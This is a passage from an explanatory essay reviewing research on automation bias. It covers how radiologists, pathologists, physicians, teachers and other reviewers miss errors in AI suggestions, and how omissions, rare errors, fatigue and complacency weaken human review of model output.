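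The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents this as a warning that the people leading the adoption of AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. But the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so these results do not justify choosing reviewers by age. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and no real student's grade depended on it. Teachers who use such a system every day would see how often it errs and might treat it differently.

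### Radiologists, pathologists and suggested readings

Some of the most worrying figures on automation bias come from an experiment done before clinics used language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers had written but presented as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

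Sánchez gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives the share of wrong suggestions that the reader replaced with the correct category, which is close to what a hospital would want to know about a review step. That share more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the errors. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests.

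Like those of Qazi and colleagues, these figures lack a baseline from readers who saw no suggestions, so the fall from about 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Some of the mammograms may have been so hard that many readers would have missed the exact category unaided. Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

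*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the markings but only 23% with them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the comparison isolates the harm from wrong advice, and in this study very experienced readers showed none.

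An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. This is better evidence of reliance on automation than most results about wrong advice, because a missing prompt contains no false statement that could persuade a reader and reassures only someone who expects the system to flag cancers. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because the study had ten readers and its test set was deliberately full of AI errors.

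The most detailed record of how experts combine their own judgement with a machine's comes from pathology. Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what share of its cells are tumour cells, because the test may miss a mutation if too few of them are. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a real AI system. Its predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for many of the others.

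Without a time limit, AI assistance reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked which estimates fell on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one common test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. So although the average error fell, experts who followed the AI across the 25% line were wrong slightly more often than right.

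The switches were rare because most experts moved only part of the way towards the AI's prediction. On average they moved about halfway from their earlier estimate, a pattern psychologists call anchoring. An expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw a prediction of 40% would typically settle near 30%, crossing the 25% line without fully accepting the AI's answer. With a prediction of 28%, the expert would have settled at about 24% and stayed on the correct side of the line. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is good and independent. But the experts also moved towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates, although less far.

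For half of the images, the experts worked under time pressure from a 10-second countdown. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But with the countdown, the wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, and the experts gave the AI's prediction more weight. A hospital that only counted reversed decisions would miss this effect. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is weak evidence that she has checked it.

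### Why the estimates differ so much

A reader who compared the headline figures might conclude that pathologists resist wrong advice almost completely and that radiologists surrender to it. Much of the difference comes from what each experiment compared and counted:

| Study | What the wrong advice was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Error-free advice from the same model | Score 14 points lower |
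| Dratsch and colleagues | Right suggestions from the same supposed AI | Correct ratings 37 to 60 points lower |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | The same readers without AI | 40 points fewer "unremarkable" ratings among inexperienced readers, no change among very experienced ones |
| Goulas and colleagues | The same wrong grade under a colleague's label | Gap 22% larger for harsh grades, no clear difference for lenient ones |
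| Rosbach and colleagues | The same experts' estimates two weeks earlier | 38 of 560 assessments changed from right to wrong |

The 7% in pathology looks small partly because its denominator, 560 assessments, includes every case in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Wrong advice could not overturn a correct judgement in any of those cases. Suppose the AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 images and the experts, working alone, had judged 80% of those correctly. Wrong advice would then have overturned 38 of 112 correct judgements, or 34%. The true figure may differ, but it must be higher than 7%. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier medical studies using the same measure found rates between 6% and 11%, so pathologists do not seem unusually resistant to wrong advice.

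The figure could also be too high. The experts' unaided estimates were off by about 14 points on average, so an expert who saw the same image again after two weeks might cross the 25% line by chance. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how often this happens. Other measures have a similar flaw. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes the trainees would have made without the suggestion.

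Two of the experiments have headline figures of 7% and 22%, but their results are much closer when measured by how far the experts moved from their own judgement towards the AI's. The pathologists moved about half of the way. The Greek teachers moved 53% of the way towards the AI's harsh grade and 46% of the way towards a colleague's, assuming they would have given the fair grade when working alone.

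The experiments also contain far more errors than reviewers usually meet. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the Qazi trial, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong. A higher error rate increases the number of errors left after review, but it could also lower the share that reviewers accept, because frequent mistakes may make them suspicious. The experiments can therefore overestimate how many errors get through in ordinary use and still underestimate how readily people accept each one.

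The order of events matters too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and that explanations from language models had a particularly strong effect when they came first. Reviewers who have not already written down their own answer have nothing to compare with the machine's, so they have to think of a reason to doubt it. The pathologists did make their own estimates first, but two weeks before they saw the AI's, so those estimates probably gave them little protection. People who review text from a language model nearly always start from the machine's answer, because they have been asked to review its draft.

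Finally, people defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category can consult little except the image and her own judgement. Even with a checklist, the Greek teachers left about half of the error in place. The lawyer can look up a citation, but to check the draft's prediction of how a judge would read the clause, she must rely mainly on her own opinion, which she formed after reading the draft.

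## Which errors a reviewer can see

Reviewers find some kinds of error far more easily than others. Anyone who compares a figure with its source can notice that a model swapped two digits, but not that it accurately copied the wrong figure. Beck and colleagues measured this difference in their experiment on company emissions figures.

Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten values, presented as an AI's, against tables from corporate reports. Each value was for one year and one "scope", an accounting category such as a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it buys. The rules for choosing a value appeared below the table. The researchers had written the values and modelled the wrong ones on errors language models had made in earlier work. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the value was wrong for four of them.

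Participants caught about 82% of the digit errors and 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the values that broke the rules. One rule required figures to cover the whole company, so a figure for a single division would be wrong even if it matched the table. Random guessing would have caught half of these errors. The participants did worse, probably because they took a match with the table as proof that the value was right.

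Only four values in the tables that counted were wrong, so each rate may partly reflect how hard one particular table was. The participants were online workers, and an emissions accountant would presumably know the rules better. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors were missed because of deference and how many because of a lack of knowledge.

A manager could not have identified the missed errors from the time people took. Participants averaged 54 seconds on a wrong value and 55 on a right one, and they averaged 55 seconds whether or not they judged the value correctly. In the raw figures, total time did not correlate with accuracy. After adjustment for personal characteristics and experimental conditions, slower participants were more accurate and caught more errors, but they also rejected more right values.

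### Effort, first impressions and attitudes

The experiment also varied how much work it took to reject a value. Half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type a correction let more wrong values through but rejected fewer right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but no different after adjustment.

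The two effects cancelled out because more than half of the values were wrong. If only a few had been wrong, as with a good model, false rejections would have fallen by more than missed errors rose, but reviewers would still have missed a larger share of the model's errors.

First impressions had no meaningful effect. The first three values were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest, but both groups did about equally well on the other seven tables. Participants may have judged each value on its own or already held opinions that three examples could not change. The first three tables took about three and a half minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the trust that reviewers build over months of use. The small bonus for accuracy also made no difference, with or without adjustment.

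Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. The difference in accuracy remained after adjustment. This is compatible with the result for the Greek teachers, whose low faith in AI was only a group average. Sceptics may differ from other people in ways the survey did not measure, so persuading reviewers to distrust AI might not make them better at the task.

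### Citations that seem to support the answer

Many AI systems now cite sources so that users can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such citations. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions by searching clinical guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

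Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without CORA to 82.6% with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA. No control group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

The most important cases for a review step are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did.

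The size of this difference is uncertain because there were so few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% without apparent support and from 17% to 53% with it. The comparison was also not randomized, because the physicians rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously, so the apparent support may not be what persuaded them. The study also did not test answers without citations, so it cannot show whether wrong answers would have misled fewer physicians without them.

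The physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, and the display highlighted the relevant sentences, so they had not simply failed to look at the sources. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed for a correct answer. The lawyer faces the same difficulty. A database search would show that a decision was invented, an error that has embarrassed lawyers in court. But if the draft cites a real decision about a similar clause, she has to read the decision closely enough to tell whether it supports the draft's conclusion.

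### When good presentation is evidence

The physicians had some reason to trust answers with apparent support. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. Taking the majority view for each question, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the answer | 143 | 11 |
| No citation seemed to support the answer | 25 | 13 |

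CORA was right on 168 of these questions and wrong on 24, so before looking at the citations, the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. A citation seemed to support 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. Any feature of an answer changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with the feature)

Apparent support therefore raised the odds that an answer was right from 7:1 to about 13:1. If citations had also seemed to support 85% of the wrong answers, the odds would have stayed at 7:1. The citations would have looked just as good, but the physicians could not have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

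Fluent prose, a confident tone and a list of reasons are weaker evidence of accuracy in a language model's output than in a person's work. Clear structure and apt citations in a junior associate's memo suggest hours of work, and someone who has spent hours on a question is more likely to have got it right. A language model can structure a wrong answer just as clearly in seconds. If developers improve a model's presentation faster than its accuracy, reviewers lose clues that used to help them.

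Apparent support was also a poor filter. A reviewer who accepted only the answers with seemingly supportive citations would have let through 11 of the 24 errors, and would have rejected 25 right answers to catch the other 13.

### When sources and explanations help

Citations can also expose errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations made them rely less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. *PaperTrail* (2026), which summarises the same experiment, adds that verifiable sources helped people rely appropriately on right answers.

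*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers open the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about data. Participants tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation. They rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. People might have acted differently if they had needed to make a decision rather than rate accuracy.

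Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly, and Chanda and colleagues describe a study in which people reported more trust in answers with randomly selected citations. These results may be consistent with the earlier ones if a citation helps mainly when the reader looks at the source and it plainly contradicts the claim. For example, if a chatbot reports that sales rose and the linked result shows that they fell, the reader can see the error at once. But a cited passage about the right disease may not contradict a false claim about it, and a citation can reassure readers who never open it but can't show them an error.

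An explanation's format also affects what reviewers do with it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or more scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model several generations old:

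| Output | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points higher (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

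The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses with correct explanations from wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Every wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning had an incorrect explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with detailed reasoning as when it came with almost none. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so one unusually persuasive mistake could change these percentages considerably.

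The reasoning format also had an advantage because the model was right more often when using it. The benefit to radiologists remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That comparison excluded the cases in which the formats differed most, so it does not rule out a benefit. Still, the experiment does not establish that asking a model for its reasoning makes its errors easier to catch.

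The list of five was the least helpful format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options can look complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. They cite older research on fault trees (diagrams of the possible causes of a failure), which suggests that this illusion grows stronger as options are added. Their experiment did not test this explanation directly.

### Errors of omission

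A draft can look complete even when it leaves out something important. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that a summary may lack a decision, quantity or condition that the reader needs even when the source supports every statement in it.

Omissions are common in medical records, where researchers have studied them most closely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a separate evaluation of 12,999 sentences, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians examined possible omissions that software had found in AI summaries of 25 hospital admissions. They confirmed an average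 of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as an omission, because every summary leaves something out. *For the record* notes that deciding what a clinical record can safely omit requires judgement. Published omission rates range from 3% to 47% (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026, in *CARE*), partly because some studies count sentences and others count whole consultations.

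To find an omission, a reviewer has to work out what should have been there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about answer keys written by language models. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page, but has to repeat the model's task to find a missing one.

Searching for omissions takes much more reading than checking what a summary says. In one set of hospital discharge records that Bedi and colleagues used, the source documents averaged about 359 sentences and the summaries about a tenth of that. A reviewer could check the summary's statements by looking up about 36 sentences, but to search for omissions she would have to read all 359. The researchers built software that highlights source sentences the summary has probably missed. When set to leave no more than 15% of omissions unhighlighted on average, it highlighted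 about 236 sentences in these records, nearly two-thirds of the source. A lawyer looking for an omitted contrary ruling has even more to search, because the ruling could be anywhere in the case law.

Language models are much worse at finding omissions than at finding false statements. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error and measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the sound one, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight task setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Chen and colleagues found that models detected wrong additions to answer keys six to seven times as often as missing entries.

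People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, though both rates could still be low. In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, which covered 75 reviews, clinicians working unaided found 50.4% of the omissions in medical summaries. When software highlighted likely omissions in the source, they found 60.3% themselves, which suggests that part of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

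Asking the models whether anything was missing did not work, even with different wording or several votes. Fox and colleagues improved performance by having the models first list the facts that the consultation had established and then look for each one in the note, but the better of the two methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Neither method worked when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, as when the examination section omits a finding that the conclusion mentions.

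A reviewer can also begin with a list of what the note should contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI-drafted notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms they had described, and recommends checking for these in particular. The physician who held the consultation can compare the note with what she remembers. A colleague who reads it a month later has no memory of the consultation, so if the note omits a drug allergy, he may assume that the patient has none.

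## Fatigue and the rarity of errors

Reviewers in most of these experiments encountered errors often, but when a lawyer is approving a good model's drafts, there may be only one error in an afternoon's reading. Psychologists have studied three reasons why she might miss it. Her attention may fade the longer she reads (the vigilance decrement). Even when she is fresh, she may miss the error because errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). She may also have stopped checking closely because the model has been right for weeks (complacency). A break might restore her attention, but errors would still be rare and the model's record would still be reassuring.

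### Attention over a long watch

Research on vigilance began with a military problem during the Second World War. British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals as the watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. At the request of the Royal Air Force, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with his clock test, in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported the occasional double step.

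According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline usually ends within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Many experiments found that people mainly became less willing to report a signal during a watch, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. False alarms also fall during a watch. People often remain just as able to recognise a signal, and this ability declined mostly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy memory load.

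The lawyer must keep the contract in mind while she reads the draft, but each paragraph stays on the page until she moves on, unlike a radar blip, which disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and reading medical scans. Experiments with more complex displays gave conflicting results. In some, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another, performance on three displays fell from the first signal. The clock test is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone tires when reading memoranda.

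### Misses when errors are rare

Researchers measure the low-prevalence effect by comparing people who do the same task but meet targets at different rates. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner did this in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Targets are rarer in their work than in most laboratory studies. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

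Detection may depend on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. If the pattern extends to text, a reviewer could have a good overall detection rate and still miss most errors of an unusual kind.

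Telling people how rare targets are does not remove the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block of images. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

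Combining several students' answers by majority vote made this worse. When the typical voter is more likely to miss a target than to see it, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it. A rule that stopped an item whenever any one person flagged it would have caught more of the cancerous cells but also raised more false alarms.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals later performed better than people who had practised with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test. Reviewers who learned the job when the model made more errors might therefore outperform colleagues who joined after it improved. It is unknown how long this advantage would last in office work.

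### Why a careful reviewer also misses more

As in the earlier example of the better model, even an ideal reviewer misses a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Suppose she notices something odd about a draft. The strength of this warning sign is its likelihood ratio, the share of wrong drafts that have it divided by the share of sound drafts that have it. Signal detection theory implies that she should flag the draft when:

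likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here *p* is again the prevalence of errors. Suppose an oddly formatted case name appears in 40% of wrong drafts and 2% of sound ones, a ratio of 20. Suppose also that a miss is twice as bad for the lawyer as a false alarm. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the threshold is 9 × ½, or 4.5, which is below the ratio, so she should flag the draft. If the model improves until only 1% are wrong, the threshold rises to 99 × ½, or 49.5, which is above the ratio, so she should accept the same draft.

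Counting drafts gives the same answer. With the older model, 1,000 drafts would include 40 wrong ones and 18 sound ones with the odd case name, so a flag from the lawyer would be right 69% of the time. With the better model, they would include 4 wrong ones and about 20 sound ones with the odd case name, so a flag from an equally skilled and conscientious lawyer would be right only 17% of the time.

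But the best threshold for the lawyer may be bad for her client. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm for her but fifty times as bad for the client, the client's threshold at 1% prevalence is about 2, and the client would want the draft flagged. The rarity of errors justifies fewer flags only to the extent that the reviewer's own stakes reflect the harm an error would do.

A change of threshold is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else.

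People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, at least on displays that contained a target. While their minds wandered, they missed more targets and raised more false alarms. They had therefore become worse at telling a target from its background, since a higher threshold for reporting targets would have reduced false alarms. In most statistical comparisons, target prevalence did little to explain the misses once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering.

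The margins between the competing statistical models were often small, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. The study relied on participants' own reports of mind wandering, and searching for a letter is much simpler than judging a legal argument. Still, the two explanations have different implications for a review step. A higher penalty for misses should make an attentive reviewer more willing to flag errors, but it may do little for one whose mind is wandering.

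### Complacency after reliable performance

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested what happens when people supervise automation while doing other work. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

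After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so high accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. Participants may have paid less attention to a system that behaved predictably.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that complacency depends largely on how people divide their attention. A lawyer who reviews drafts between phone calls would be more prone to it than one who only reviews drafts. Organisations often adopt models so that their staff can do other work.

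People who use language models describe something similar. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One recalled examining a system's work at first and then easing off: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after a model cited an article that did not exist. Several had not noticed that they were accepting outputs unchecked until one turned out to be wrong, so interviews may understate how often this happens.

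### Whether the effects extend to code and text

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that track how people check model output from task to task. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each asked a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the six were correct, two failed an automated check that displayed a comment about the problem, and two passed the check despite having a defect (a "silent" defect). Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data.

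Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success undoes the alertness a failure creates. Participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure only boosted detection temporarily, the rate should have returned to roughly that level rather than fallen to 9%. Chance or differences between the people probably account for part of the drop.

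The experiment provides no evidence of fatigue. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves they saw the results of their first three solutions, and some then suspected a trap, so feedback and practice could have hidden any loss of attention. Four of the six functions were also defective at first, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens when errors are rare.

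Participants were bad at judging their own checking. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had left a silent defect in place. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when their checking has lapsed.

It could look for signs in its records instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as an agent's work becomes more complex. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. Reviewers also get faster with practice, so falling review times don't prove that they are missing more errors, but are a reason to test whether they are.

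Beck and colleagues found that early suggestions made no meaningful difference to later checking, which is the main result that seems to contradict complacency. But their ten-item task took about ten minutes, which left little time for attention to decline, and errors were common throughout. Participants also had nothing else to do, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency under that condition. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

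Other experiments also use short histories. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an adviser argued for the correct answer on two or all four of the introductory questions, and participants learned the right answer to each before they reached the question that counted. Four questions may create a first impression, but they cannot reproduce months of nearly faultless output. A more direct test would measure whether people still catch a failure after a long run of correct outputs. One team has designed such an experiment, in which 200 people would look for simulated phishing emails, but as of May 2026 it had published only the plan.

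Most of the evidence over longer periods concerns beliefs. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which the share of respondents who thought that all of an AI's answers to simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 48%. Each wave had only 19 to 32 respondents, and they may have been right to trust newer models more. The survey did not measure whether they caught fewer errors.

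Much of the available material on reviewing for a full working day is practitioners' experience. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, by a practitioner writing as behavioralengineer, describes approving the fortieth AI proposal of the day at 16:30 because it looks as reasonable as the previous thirty-nine. The essay attributes this partly to decision fatigue, a drift towards the easiest option after many decisions. The scene is plausible, but it does not show how many errors a reviewer would miss at 16:30 that she would have caught at 9:00.

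### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Clinicians have edited AI-drafted messages and notes in practice for several years, so their work should be good evidence about checking over time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Researchers commonly measured how much the text changed and how long it was.

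Edits don't reliably show how carefully a physician checked a draft. A physician can soften the tone of a reply and overlook a wrong dose in the same sentence. If physicians edit less after six months, the drafts may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading closely. Researchers would have to compare the final messages with the patients' records, early and late in the period, to tell which.

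Studies of clinical notes have a similar limitation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used software that listened to consultations and drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of these notes for errors, or about 11 each. Because the physicians who used the drafts also assessed them, the assessment left out any errors they overlooked.

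Averages may also hide clinicians who have stopped checking. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites earlier work showing that how much clinicians edit varies by person, medical specialty and section of the note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of the drafts and final versions of 200 notes, points out that longer notes are harder to review efficiently and can bury important information.

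Review can work very well when errors are frequent. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Anyone reviewing such notes would soon learn to expect mistakes. Language models' errors can be much rarer, at least when counted by sentence. In the evaluation mentioned earlier, only 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, though *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of these could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care.

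Whether this error rate counts as low depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. If hallucinations occurred at random in one of every 68 sentences, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one, and about 23% would contain a serious one. The visual-search experiments do not show which of these rates would affect a physician's attention, because each image in them required a single decision. A physician who signs whole notes might stay alert because so many of them need correcting, or she might lose concentration during the dozens of correct sentences between errors.

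## When output grows faster than people can review it

A reviewer who stays alert all afternoon can still read only so many drafts. If a firm's model writes 40 memoranda a day and its lawyer can check 10 of them properly, the other 30 must wait, go unused or go out unchecked. Several economists and software engineers conclude that human review will ultimately limit how much organisations can use AI, however good the models become. Their argument has four premises:

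1. Someone must verify consequential output before an organisation relies on it.
2. Only people can verify it, or at least only people can answer for it if it is wrong.
3. The amount that people can verify grows slowly, because it depends on their time and expertise.
4. The amount that models produce has no comparable limit.

If all four are true, a firm that buys a faster model gets a longer queue and little extra work that it can use.

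Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, bases the argument on responsibility. Ronacher, a programmer, expects machines to review code before any person sees it, and to be the most critical reviewers available. But he argues that people still have to understand what machines produce, because machines cannot be accountable. This version of the argument does not depend on models being bad at checking, but it assumes that a person has to understand a piece of work to answer for it, which isn't always so. Ronacher himself compares the situation to the textile industry, where responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. A shop could answer for its chatbot's mistakes in a similar way, by refunding customers, but a hospital could not make up for a fatal dose with a refund.

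### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the argument into an economic model. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The model compares two costs for each kind of work. The cost to automate it falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result moves much more slowly, because it depends on human time, on experience, and on how long people must wait to learn whether a decision was right. Together the two costs divide all work into four zones:

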